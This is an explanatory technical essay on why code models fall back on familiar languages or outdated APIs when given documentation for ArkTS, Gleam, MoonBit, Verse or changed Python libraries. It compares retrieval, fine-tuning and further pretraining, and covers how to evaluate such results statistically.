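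In a language such as Verse, the renamed prompt probably understates the total influence of JavaScript, because renaming removes only part of it. If the request still mentions a button, that word may be enough to suggest `addEventListener`. New API names also don't change the syntax a model uses, so it can still write `==` or a lambda.

### Comparing the results task by task

The totals don't show how individual tasks changed. A rise from 70 to 80 passing tasks could mean that 11 tasks went from failing to passing and 1 went from passing to failing, in which case renaming helped far more often than it hurt. But the same rise could also come from 24 tasks improving and 14 getting worse. Renaming would then have broken many programs that the model could otherwise write, and the net gain might be luck.

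*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same items. It uses only the tasks whose result changed:

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

This gives 8.3 for 11 and 1, which chance alone would reach less than 1% of the time. For 24 and 14 it gives 2.6, which chance alone would reach about 10% of the time. Comparing only the totals cannot distinguish these cases. The margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 12 points either way, so the clear improvement in the first case would look like noise.

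Results for individual tasks also link each failure to a likely cause. If the button task fails with the retrieval prompt but passes with all the later ones, the search probably caused the failure. If it passes only after renaming, the old names probably did. Some tasks won't follow this order. For example, a task may pass with retrieval but fail with the oracle prompt. This can happen because a hand-picked passage displaced something useful, or by chance.

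Several attempts per task reduce this randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which tasks range evenly from impossible to certain. Four attempts per task halve the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of tasks is itself a source of chance. With several attempts, each task has a pass rate instead of a single result. McNemar's test then no longer fits, and the team can use the differences in pass rate:

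standard error = √(variance of the task differences / number of tasks)

The average difference plus or minus about two standard errors gives a rough 95% interval. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Miller advises against lowering it just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under study. The test should use the same temperature as the team's real system.

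Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much these methods help on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. If only their total scores are compared, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them task by task reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. Two versions of a prompt for the same model usually have more in common than two models do, so the method should suit the five-prompt test well.

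A hundred tasks is still a small sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that standard 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at that size. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 5.5% to 17.4% for the 10 passes without documentation. The uncertainty is larger still if many tasks use the same function, because one habit of the model can then decide the result on all of them. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions came in groups.

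Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models in which testing all six pairs produced at least one spurious difference 19% of the time. The paper recommends one overall test first, then a stricter threshold for each pair. For the four gains in the table, the simplest correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by four, which gives 1.25%. The gain with 11 tasks improved and 1 worsened is still significant at that threshold.

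### Reading the remaining failures

Twenty tasks still fail when the prompt has the correct documentation, no competing text and unfamiliar names. Someone has to read these programs, along with those that pass only after renaming. The reader first checks the saved prompt to confirm that it contained the complete passage, then looks at the first wrong line of the program, since later errors often follow from it.

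The published failures on ndonnx show how hard it can be to tell whether a model overrode, missed or misread the documentation. In one from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt gives the signature of `ndonnx.where` with three arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B calls it with one. The model may have misread the signature, or it may have treated the function as the `where` in NumPy, the most widely used array library for Python, which does accept a single argument.

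It can help to ask the model separately how many arguments `where` takes according to the passage. If it answers three but still writes code that passes one, it can read the passage but doesn't apply it. If it answers one, it has misread the passage, perhaps because of NumPy. The renamed prompt can help check this, since any influence from NumPy should weaken once `where` has an unfamiliar name.

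In a failure from Li and colleagues, the model filled a gap in the documentation, though its error looks even more like an override. Asked to average each number in a series with its neighbours, it called `ndx.average`, which exists in NumPy but not in ndonnx. The supplied documentation covered only the array type and a function called `maximum`. It described no way to calculate an average, so the model had nothing to override on that point. Oracle documentation usually covers the functions in a reference solution, so a model that takes another route may need documentation it wasn't given.

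In another of their examples, the model has to scale each row of a table to a given mean, but it uses the row's sum instead of its mean. Every function it calls exists, and the error is an ordinary programming mistake that neither better search nor different names would fix. Some of the 20 failures may also come from errors in the documentation or the tests. It helps if two people sort the programs separately, without knowing which prompt produced them, because someone who expects to find JavaScript habits tends to find them.

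### An experiment with invented conflicts

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) studied knowledge conflicts in a setting much like the clean prompt, where the model gets a short programming problem and one statement that contradicts its habits. The study used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on Python problems from two public collections.

Each model first solved a problem with no contradiction in the prompt, and the researchers treated that answer as its parametric knowledge. Software then found the functions and operators in the answer, and the researchers wrote a statement that contradicted one of them, so every conflict concerned something the model had used.

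There were three kinds of statement. Function deprecation states that a function no longer exists and that programs cannot call it. Operator deprecation states the same about an operator, such as `+`. Function replacement also names a substitute that works identically, such as `new_len` for `len`. The wording randomly presented the change as a fact about Python, a feature of its latest version, or a rule of an imaginary language that is otherwise like Python.

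For both kinds of deprecation, an answer counts as parametric if it contains the forbidden function or operator and as conflicting if it doesn't. "Conflicting" means the answer agrees with the statement in the prompt. For replacement, an answer is parametric if it contains only the old function and conflicting if it contains only the new one. Answers with both or neither form a separate group. The table gives the percentages of parametric and conflicting answers, in that order.

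| Kind of conflict | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecation | 95 / 5 | 84 / 16 | 83 / 17 |
| Operator deprecation | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 89 / 11 |
| Function replacement | 83 / 2 | 76 / 9 | 52 / 26 |

In the code results, parametric answers prevailed in every case, but the larger models followed the prompt more often than the smaller ones. This conflicts with the paper's general conclusion that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. The conclusion does fit the results for capital cities, where the 1B model gave the false capital from a plain statement in the prompt 48% of the time and the 8B model less than 1%. The models followed false statements far more often on Olympic medal winners, a subject they knew less well. The 8B model followed a plain false statement about those 77% of the time.

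Following the statement did not guarantee a working program. The 8B model's program was correct about four times in five when it avoided a deprecated function, but only a little over half the time when it switched to the replacement. The share of all its answers that both followed the prompt and worked was 14% in both cases, so Bae and colleagues' suggestion that naming a substitute may do more harm than good seems too strong for this model.

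These figures reveal less about real documentation than their size suggests. Python is not going to remove `+`, so there is good reason for a model not to follow a prompt stating otherwise. Bae and colleagues themselves call such a change improbable, and operator deprecation was the conflict on which the 3B and 8B models followed the prompt least often. Removing a basic function is hardly more believable. The imaginary-language wording avoids this objection, but the published figures combine it with the other wordings. Some of what the experiment counts as reliance on training may therefore be sensible resistance to a false statement.

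The models were also small, and the prompts contained a single sentence where real documentation would explain the new function and show an example. These results are good evidence that a small model can disregard a rule in its prompt, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often a current model disregards real documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) is more relevant to that question because it uses real changes to library APIs.

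### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Bae and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model's answer would be parametric or conflicting. The probes used the numbers the model passes from one layer to the next at the first token of the answer. When trained and tested on code, they reached 100% accuracy in many layers of all three models.

That is probably less impressive than it sounds. The data had 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so a probe may have succeeded largely by recognising which kind was in the prompt, which would be much easier than predicting which function the model would write several lines later.

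A harder test was to train the probes on the questions about capitals and medals and then use them on code. Most layers scored near 50%, no better than guessing. The best result was 80.65%, in one layer of the 8B model. Neighbouring layers reached 63% and 73%, and the next layer after those scored 50%. One layer of the 3B model scored only 28%, which means the pattern learned from the questions was mostly reversed in code. Since 80.65% is the highest of 76 results across the three models, a team that had to choose a layer in advance should expect less. A second, more flexible type of probe scored 50% in the layer where the simple one did best.

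The researchers then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. They calculated how those numbers typically differ between prompts with and without a conflict, and kept the part of the difference that the probe used. They then added or subtracted that part in the layer where the probe worked best, and counted a success when the answer changed to the intended kind.

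The abstract reports a best improvement of 12.6% over a random baseline. The results give the same figure as the overall success rate when a probe trained on questions steered the 8B model's code, with no separate figure for the baseline. That overall rate combines a 25% success rate for steering towards the model's own knowledge with only 9% for steering towards the prompt, a difference that matters for documentation. With probes trained on code itself, the 8B model switched to following the prompt in 6% of cases on one set of problems and 11% on the other.

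Steering seems to work better on the choice of language. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that a similar method could steer three open code models towards a chosen language or library, often even when the prompt asked for the opposite. Steering too strongly made the code worse. The method also needs example prompts for both options, and the pairs it handled were well known, such as Python and C++. Steering away from JavaScript might stop a model from writing `addEventListener`, but the model would still have to get `InteractedWithEvent` from the documentation page.

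## Writing in a stricter or rarer language: documentation compared with further training

ArkTS is the main language for writing apps for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. It takes much of its syntax from TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added, but its compiler rejects a good deal of ordinary TypeScript. A model trained on TypeScript can therefore write ArkTS that looks right but doesn't compile. Documentation in the prompt prevents some of these errors. Two studies below, one on HarmonyOS and one on the much rarer languages Gleam and MoonBit, compared documentation with further training on the same tasks. Training helped far more in both.

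### Ordinary TypeScript that ArkTS rejects

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArkEval*, call ArkTS a false friend of TypeScript. Their example begins with two lines of valid TypeScript:

```
let user: any = { name: "Alice" };
user.age = 30;
```

The type `any` turns off type checking for a variable, so the second line can give `user` an age that the object lacked when the program created it. The ArkTS compiler needs to know the layout of each object before the program runs, so it accepts neither `any` nor a property that appears later. An ArkTS programmer has to declare every property in advance:

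```
class User {
    name: string = "";
    age: number = 0;
}

let user = new User();
user.name = "Alice";
user.age = 30;
```

This version is also valid TypeScript. A model's training data will have included plenty of similar code, so documentation only has to make one familiar form more likely than another. The Verse developer's problem was harder because the model had to produce a name, `InteractedWithEvent`, that it might never have learned.

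Some TypeScript habits cause no compiler error. ArkTS apps use a framework called ArkUI, which redraws part of the screen when a variable marked `@State` changes. If a model stores the new value in an unmarked variable, the program can compile and run without updating the screen.

### Documentation for ArkTS repairs

Xie and colleagues built 502 tasks, most of them bug repairs, from the histories of nine public code repositories. Of these, 414 come from the official sample apps for OpenHarmony, the open-source version of HarmonyOS. The model gets a description of the problem and some of the project's files, and has one attempt to edit the code. It can't run the compiler or the tests. Software then checks whether the edited project compiles and passes both a test that reproduces the original problem and any tests the project already had. A model's pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves on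 a single attempt, with all tests passing.

Eight models current in July 2026 attempted the tasks without documentation. Between 12.35% and 54.38% of their patches compiled, and their pass@1 ranged from 3.19% to 19.32%. glm-5.2 had the highest compile rate but solved only 8.37% of the tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol solved 19.32%, although just 34.26% of its patches compiled. A high compile rate is therefore weak evidence of skill in ArkTS, since a patch that changes very little may compile without repairing anything.

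Xie and colleagues then ran three of these models and an older one, MiniMax M2.5, with RAG. The search covered official syntax guides, explanations of compiler errors and code examples. It added up to four passages each of documentation and example code to the prompt, with a limit of 12,000 characters.

| Model | Patches that compile, without and with documentation (%) | Pass@1, without and with documentation (%) |
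|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 34.26 → 46.02 | 19.32 → 20.92 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 41.43 → 50.00 | 5.18 → 8.17 |
| minimax-m3 | 44.42 → 51.79 | 7.17 → 10.36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.50 → 28.88 | 1.99 → 2.79 |

Compile rates rose by 4.38 to 11.75 percentage points, and pass@1 by 0.80 to 3.19 points. For gpt-5.6-sol, 231 patches compiled instead of 172. The published totals don't show which tasks changed, but McNemar's test statistic is at least 8.6 even in the least favourable case, where no task compiled both times. A value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The same model solved only 8 more tasks, which could easily be chance.

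It makes sense that compiling improved more than solving, because a syntax guide can steer a model away from a forbidden type but can't show it where the bug is. Xie and colleagues did not sort the compiler errors by kind, so their results don't show how many came from TypeScript habits.

Many failures probably had nothing to do with TypeScript. Each model first had to choose which files to edit from ten that a search supplied. For 198 of the 502 tasks, none of the ten needed repair. In a separate trial on 24 tasks, Xie and colleagues supplied the files that the project's developers had changed, and the number of solved tasks rose from 1 to 11. ArkTS rules may explain some of the 13 remaining failures, but so may vague descriptions of the problem or faulty reasoning about the repair.

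A small comparison suggests that ArkTS is harder for models than TypeScript. MiniMax M2.5 solved 24% of 50 TypeScript repairs, and 68% of its patches compiled, far more than in ArkTS even with documentation. But the projects and bugs differed between the two languages, so the language may account for only part of that gap.

The prompts in the ArkTS experiment already contained the project's own ArkTS code, which shows the model the right style, so the gains measure what documentation adds to existing examples. The repository records date from July 2025 or earlier, so some models may have trained on the correct repairs.

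### Training models on ArkTS

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the odds equation, it can improve the model's starting odds.

In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model, on 924 records of agents working on ArkTS projects. They discarded records in which the project failed to compile or a second model judged from screenshots that the app did not match the request.

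The test set was 168 requests from HarmonyOS developers for complete new apps. Further training raised the share of GLM-4.7's projects that compiled from 42.77% to 61.31%. The abstract's figure of 43.34% is the relative increase. The share that compiled and also looked right in screenshots rose from 31.54% to 44.05%. Among the projects that compiled, about 74% looked right before training and 72% afterwards, so nearly all of the improvement came from compiling more often.

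The errors changed much as the false-friend explanation predicts. Most of the original model's compile failures came from breaking rules specific to ArkTS, above all the ban on `any`. Errors involving `any` fell considerably after training, though Ye and colleagues give no count. They show two programs for the same request. The original model used `any` and looked up properties in the form `obj["key"]`, which ArkTS rejects. The trained model declared the properties and their types, and accessed them with a dot. This is the most direct evidence here that TypeScript habits cause ArkTS failures, but Ye and colleagues did not test whether a documentation page about `any` would have worked as well.

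Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared documentation with further training in *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development*, using HarmonyOS API documentation for both. They turned the documentation into a graph that links each class to its methods. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than those they planned to train, then wrote programming questions about these APIs and answered them with the relevant documentation in its prompt. This produced 6,400 examples about single APIs and 1,600 that combined several.

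To choose the combinations, they measured how unfamiliar DeepSeek-V3 was with each API:

unfamiliarity = −log₂ P(method | class)

P is the probability that DeepSeek-V3 assigns to the method belonging to that class. A probability of 1/2 gives an unfamiliarity of 1, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3. A search through the graph favoured chains of APIs with high total unfamiliarity, so the combined examples concentrated on the APIs least familiar to the model.

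The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best of the small models they trained.

| Help given to the model | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.33 |
| Documentation through RAG | 9.26 |
| Fine-tuning on the 6,400 single-API examples | 10.19 |
| Fine-tuning on the 1,600 combined examples | 9.26 |
| Fine-tuning on all 8,000 examples | 25.00 |

The trained model also beat GPT-4o, which scored 17.59% without documentation or extra training. The percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 108. If the test had 108 tasks, then compared with no help, the model solved one more task with RAG and 18 more after full fine-tuning.

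Liu and colleagues blame RAG's poor result on a large collection full of bare definitions, which made it hard to find everything a task needed. Better retrieval might have narrowed the gap, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote useful training examples when it had the right documentation in its prompt. The fine-tuned model also gained from DeepSeek-V3's programming ability, which documentation can't supply.

Liu and colleagues give examples of the errors but don't count them. In a program for breadth-first search, GPT-4o got the logic right but left out the imports, used `any` and called methods that HarmonyOS's `ArrayList` class doesn't have. In a separate comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen model added missing imports and stopped calling nonexistent methods. Those hallucinated API calls are the closest parallel in the ArkTS evidence to `addEventListener` in Verse.

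Even fewer examples may be enough for short functions. In *Beyond Code Translation*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 16 billion parameters on 1,752 pairs of descriptions and code from the official ArkTS documentation. The models then translated 200 Java functions into ArkTS, and 67–70% of the translations passed their tests, roughly three times as many as before fine-tuning. The pass rate was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for GPT-4.1, but the paper describes their task as direct translation and mentions no documentation in their prompts. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn a lot from official examples, though it gives little evidence that such a model would beat a large one that could consult the same examples.

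### Gleam and MoonBit

Models struggle with ArkTS partly because they were trained on so much code in a similar language, whereas they have been trained on very little Gleam or MoonBit. Gleam is a functional language whose first stable version appeared in March 2024. MoonBit is a general-purpose language for cloud and edge computing whose compiler became available in December 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 public repositories in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 22,200 in Racket, which is itself a rare language, and 21.5 million in Python.

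In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated three sets of programming tasks into both languages. They took 154 tasks from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, both collections of short Python problems, and 227 hard tasks from the multilingual set McEval. For each task, the model was given a description and the first line of a function and had to write the rest. Each model attempted every task ten times. Gleam's creator checked 50 of the translated tasks and found no major problems.

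GPT-4o, o3-mini and two open Qwen models solved 70–89% of the hard tasks in Python but about 1% or less in Gleam and MoonBit. Scores on the easier sets reached 20%, although some of those tasks hardly test knowledge of the language. One MoonBit task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the function's first line, and the body `return l * l * l;` would also work in Java, so a model can get the right answer by following a habit from a dominant language.

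Most of the wrong programs had syntax errors, which caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In more common languages, they typically caused less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where they caused about 30%. The study didn't count hallucinated API calls with correct syntax as syntax errors, so their frequency is unknown. Giagnorio and colleagues also didn't record which languages the bad syntax came from. Their results are therefore better evidence that the models lacked knowledge than that earlier training overrode new information.

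#### Examples, retrieved summaries and a manual

Giagnorio and colleagues first tried to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. One method used few-shot examples, samples of code for the model to imitate. Software picked the five functions from public repositories that were most similar to the task.

The RAG setup used the official documentation, but the model that wrote the program received only summaries of it. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, planned the program, wrote a search query for each step and summarised the five best passages for each query. The larger model could not recover any detail that GPT-4o mini left out.

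Few-shot examples did better than RAG in 15 of 24 comparisons. They reduced syntax errors by 15.36%, compared with 8.94% for RAG, presumably because working code shows where the keywords, types and brackets go. Five examples raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval in Gleam from 7.60% to 15.45%. On the hard Gleam tasks, however, they raised it only from 0.97% to 1.23%, and RAG raised it to 2.16%.

Poor retrieval could have explained such low scores, so the researchers also prepared a manual for each language that covered everything the tasks required. GPT-4.1 wrote the manuals, with short explanations and code examples, and two of the researchers checked them against the original documentation. This is close to an oracle prompt, except that every task got the same manual, most of which was irrelevant to any one task. With the manual, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 15.58% of the HumanEval tasks in Gleam,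 up from 6.49%, but only 1.76% of the hard ones. In MoonBit it solved 6.61% of the hard tasks. Better retrieval alone would therefore probably not have made these models perform well.

These scores are a reason not to be too optimistic about unfamiliar languages. Thimmaiah and colleagues found that rules in the prompt were enough for most predictions about short programs with new symbols. But errors add up over a long program, just as they do over ten calls, so a modest improvement per line can determine whether a model is useful on hard tasks. If a manual gives each line an independent 90% chance of being right (an invented figure), a 30-line function comes out right only 4% of the time. If training raises the chance per line to 96%, the function comes out right 29% of the time.

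#### Further pretraining and the weight difference

The researchers also trained models on public Gleam and MoonBit code. For fine-tuning, they needed functions with written descriptions, which came to 3.6 million tokens in Gleam and 0.5 million in MoonBit. Further pretraining only requires the model to predict the next token, so they could also use whole files and the documentation. That gave them 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, nearly all of it code.

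Further pretraining has a drawback. It can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. They then added that ability by arithmetic on the weights:

W_new = W_language + (W_instruct − W_base)

W_base stands for the original base model's weights, and W_instruct for those of the instruction-following version from the same developer. W_language is the base model's weights after further pretraining on Gleam or MoonBit. The difference in brackets is the change in weights from the developer's instruction training.

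The formula applies to each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.48 in the instruction-following model and 0.53 after training on Gleam. Its new value is 0.53 + (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.51. All the models must have the same architecture and size, or their weights won't correspond. The calculation takes very little compute and can run on an ordinary processor.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved. The first three rows use its instruction-following version, and the last two start from its base version.

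| Method | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.49 | 0.40 | 11.04 | 0.88 |
| Manual in the prompt | 15.58 | 1.76 | 32.47 | 6.61 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.74 | 3.04 | 34.74 | 10.93 |
| Further pretraining | 32.99 | 12.47 | 41.62 | 25.86 |
| Further pretraining and weight difference | 56.23 | 26.08 | 50.71 | 32.60 |

On the hard Gleam tasks, the retrained Qwen model scored 26.08%, about twelve times GPT-4o's score with RAG. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen did no better than GPT-4o when it had the manual. After either kind of training, syntax errors made up less than 20% of the failures, a share similar to that in common languages. Even so, the best Gleam score is far below the 70.57% that the original Qwen model reached on the same hard tasks in Python.

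The method also worked on a smaller model, though less consistently. Qwen 3 8B scored 22.33% on the hard Gleam tasks, higher than Qwen 3 32B scored with any of the other methods. On the hard MoonBit tasks, adding the weight difference barely changed the score (19.87% before and 19.82% after), and across all the MoonBit tasks syntax errors rose from 545 to 1,863. A team that copies the method should therefore test the model before and after the addition.

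This is strong evidence that training can teach a model a language that a manual in the prompt can't. But it is not a fair comparison of training and documentation, because the training data contained thousands of files of working code, while the manual was short. Gleam's entire official documentation came to about 100,000 tokens, which would fit in the prompt of many current models, but Giagnorio and colleagues did not test a prompt containing all of it.

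GPT-4o and o3-mini are also old models, with training data that ends in October 2023, before either language had a stable release. Newer models have probably seen more of both languages and may also use documentation better, so 2.16% is a poor estimate of how well RAG works in Gleam today.

### What a stronger model or an agent can do without retraining

Sometimes a different model avoids the mistake without any extra training. Triton is a language for programming graphics processors that uses Python's syntax. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, show a Triton function by Google's Gemma 3 27B that should multiply selected elements of two vectors and add up the results. Its loop contains these lines:

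```
index = indexes[i]
accumulator += a[index] * b[index]
```

In Python, square brackets pick an element out of a list. In Triton, `a` is a pointer, meaning an address in memory, and the program has to load each value explicitly:

```
index = tl.load(indexes + i)
accumulator += tl.load(a + index) * tl.load(b + index)
```

OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make this mistake. A single task from early 2025 is weak evidence of how often either kind of model gets Triton right, but it does show that a false friend can mislead one model and not another. Gemma had clearly learned some Triton, since it used the language's own functions elsewhere in the same program.

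Models sometimes borrow from a less popular language that resembles the one they are writing. Gu and colleagues quote an observation by Blinn and colleagues that models writing Hazel, a small functional language, often borrow from OCaml and Elm. Both are far less common than Python but much closer to Hazel. Models can also invent names without borrowing from another language. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, a model correctly chose to use Dirichlet's theorem on primes but called it by a plausible name that doesn't exist in Lean's library. Checking only for JavaScript or Python habits will miss errors like these.

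Agents can do more because they can compile and correct their code. Ma and colleagues had Anthropic's agent Claude Code convert 14 Android apps, ranging from 405 to 130,947 lines, to HarmonyOS. It ran on a Claude Sonnet model (version 4.6 according to the abstract, 4.5 according to the rest of the paper) and was to keep revising each app until it compiled. Reviewers scored the results from 0 to 100, with an average of 77.5 for how many of the original features were present and 74.1 for how correctly they worked. These scores suggest that a model without ArkTS training can do much of the conversion when it has a compiler, though they are not comparable with Claude's 33% on the Java functions.

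Scores for individual apps varied widely around the averages. The two smallest apps scored 100 on everything. A news reader of 28,303 lines scored only 47.5 for features, but it scored 87.5 with a much simpler system that prompted the same model and fed back compiler errors.

Ma and colleagues' system did somewhat better overall than Claude Code, averaging 83.9 against 80.0, and took about 11 minutes per app instead of 16. In this system, Claude planned and wrote the translation, and a fine-tuned 16-billion-parameter model corrected the ArkTS errors that the compiler found. The system also divided the work between features differently, so the fine-tuned model may account for only part of the improvement. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, which is another reason to treat the difference in scores with caution.

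### When training is worth its cost

Computing time is often a relatively cheap part of further training. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, and Ma and colleagues used a single A100, a data-centre processor. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training Ye and colleagues' larger models, however, took 64 to 256 of Huawei's Ascend processors.

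Giagnorio and colleagues' Gleam training falls between these cases. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, five passes over 28.3 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take very roughly 60 hours on one A100 running at 40% of its top speed. At a few dollars an hour, that would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

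The larger expense in further training is people's time. Giagnorio and colleagues spent about 340 hours on their benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues spent about 300 on theirs. A team training a model for its own use can use fewer tasks, but it needs tests in the target language to know whether the training worked. It also has to collect and clean the training code.

A rough estimate of the benefit is:

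hours saved per year = requests per year × increase in the share solved × hours saved per solved task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes 10,000 requests a year, that training raises the share solved by 10 percentage points, and that each extra success saves 15 minutes. Training then saves 250 hours a year. If the preparation takes 400 hours, the team loses 150 hours overall in the first year. With 30,000 requests, training saves 750 hours, and the team gains 350 hours overall.

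The increase should be measured against the best cheaper option. The comparison should include a stronger model, a few good code examples alongside the documentation, and an agent that can run the compiler, since a bare prompt will rarely be the best of the cheaper options. For a language such as ArkTS, which resembles TypeScript but forbids some of its forms, the comparison could also include a short list of those forms with their permitted replacements. An ordinary reference page may not point out these mistakes as directly. None of the ArkTS studies tested such a list on its own, though it would take an afternoon to write.

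Training makes most sense for a language that no available model writes well, when many people will use the result and enough code exists to learn from. A fairly small amount of code can be enough, as with MoonBit, where it came from 262 repositories. A company with a private language may have no alternative to training if its code can't leave its computers. But training requires a model with available weights, and the weight-difference method requires both the base and instruction-following versions. Giagnorio and colleagues had to use the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for this method because no 32-billion base version was available.

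The case for further training is weaker when a language changes quickly. MoonBit, for instance, gained a feature called virtual packages in May 2025. A team can add a new page to its documentation index the same day, but a trained model needs another round of training on new examples. Until then, its training favours the old version of the language.

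## Following documentation when a familiar API has changed

A model's training can favour an old version of a library just as it can favour an old version of a language. Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, used to control the smoothing of a violin plot through a parameter called `bw`. Version 0.13.0 calls for `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. When Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot in that version, with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, it wrote:

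```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

Everything on this line is right except the last parameter, which should be `bw_adjust=1.5`.

Changes like this one allow the cleanest available test of whether a model follows documentation. If a popular library changed after the model's training data ended, the data almost certainly contains the old usage, which is common in public code, and lacks the new one. Researchers can put the correct page in the prompt by hand, which rules out a failed search, and then run the generated program against the version that introduced the change.

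The conflict here is between two versions of a library rather than two languages. The model can already write Python, so unfamiliarity with the language can't explain its failures, as it could in Gleam or Verse. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the rates below are poor estimates for rarer languages and could be off in either direction. The old call was once correct in exactly this place, so the model may be more prone to write it than to write `addEventListener` in Verse. However, the model can also write the rest of the program without help, which makes failure less likely.

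### The old habit without documentation

Maintainers often deprecate a function before they remove it, meaning they advise against using it and usually name a replacement. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. In open-source code, they found 9,022 functions that used an old call and 19,103 that used a new one. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line without documentation.

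Most completions contained neither call. Of those that contained one, 25–38% used the old call, depending on the model. This share depended heavily on the surrounding code. The models chose the old call 70–90% of the time where the original programmer had used it, but only 9–18% of the time where the programmer had used the new one. Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the six open models gave to the two names, and found the same pattern. The starting odds in the odds equation therefore depend on the code already in the file, so a developer who wants a current API in an old project probably starts from worse odds than one with an empty file.

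The researchers then took the cases in which a model had written the old call in up-to-date code, and added a comment naming the replacement. The smallest model then used the replacement 25.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 used it 97.2% of the time. But GPT-3.5's new line exactly matched the programmer's original in only 20.5% of cases. Some of the differences were surely harmless, but Wang and colleagues found that the model struggled to use the replacements correctly. Evaluations therefore need to measure separately whether a model chooses the right function and whether it uses that function correctly.

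### Real updates with the documentation in the prompt

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) made those measurements in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 real updates to Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy, whereas Bae and colleagues invented their deprecation notices. The updates all came from versions released after December 2023, and the 11 models tested all had training cutoffs before that month. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o mini.

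In 45 of the updates, the library deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. In 128, it changed a function's name, parameters or return type. The remaining 97 were new functions.

Each prompt asked for a short program that demonstrated the updated API. It also briefly described the update, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. A second version of the prompt also included the full documentation, with the function's signature, parameters and usage notes.

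Full documentation raised the adoption rate, which counts any attempt to use the updated API, from 74.64% to 92.87% on average. The executable rate is the share of adopting programs that ran without an error, and it rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. Because the second rate leaves out every program that ignored the update, multiplying the two gives the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran:

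description only: 0.7464 × 0.4255 ≈ 0.32

description and documentation: 0.9287 × 0.6636 ≈ 0.62

Documentation raised the share of usable programs from about 32% to 62%, which still left more than a third unusable. These published averages weight the three kinds of update equally. Counting individual programs instead gives a somewhat smaller improvement, from 34% to 58%.

Even the shorter prompt told the model what had changed, so the experiment measures what a full page adds to a brief note, not what the models would have written with no information. The prompts also named the function to use, whereas a developer usually describes a goal and leaves the model to find the function among several retrieved passages, so these models would probably adopt fewer updates in everyday use. The researchers did not test the programs' output, so a program that ran may still have given the wrong result.

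The adoption rate is also imprecise because another model, GPT-5 mini, decided whether each program had adopted its update. It agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000, so it was wrong about 9% of the time. Because this error rate exceeds the 7% of programs written with documentation that failed to adopt the update, the 7% is a rough figure.

### Small changes to familiar functions

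Modified functions benefited least from documentation. The table gives percentages for the description alone and for the description with documentation added. The last column comes from counting individual programs.

| Kind of update | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Programs that adopted the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
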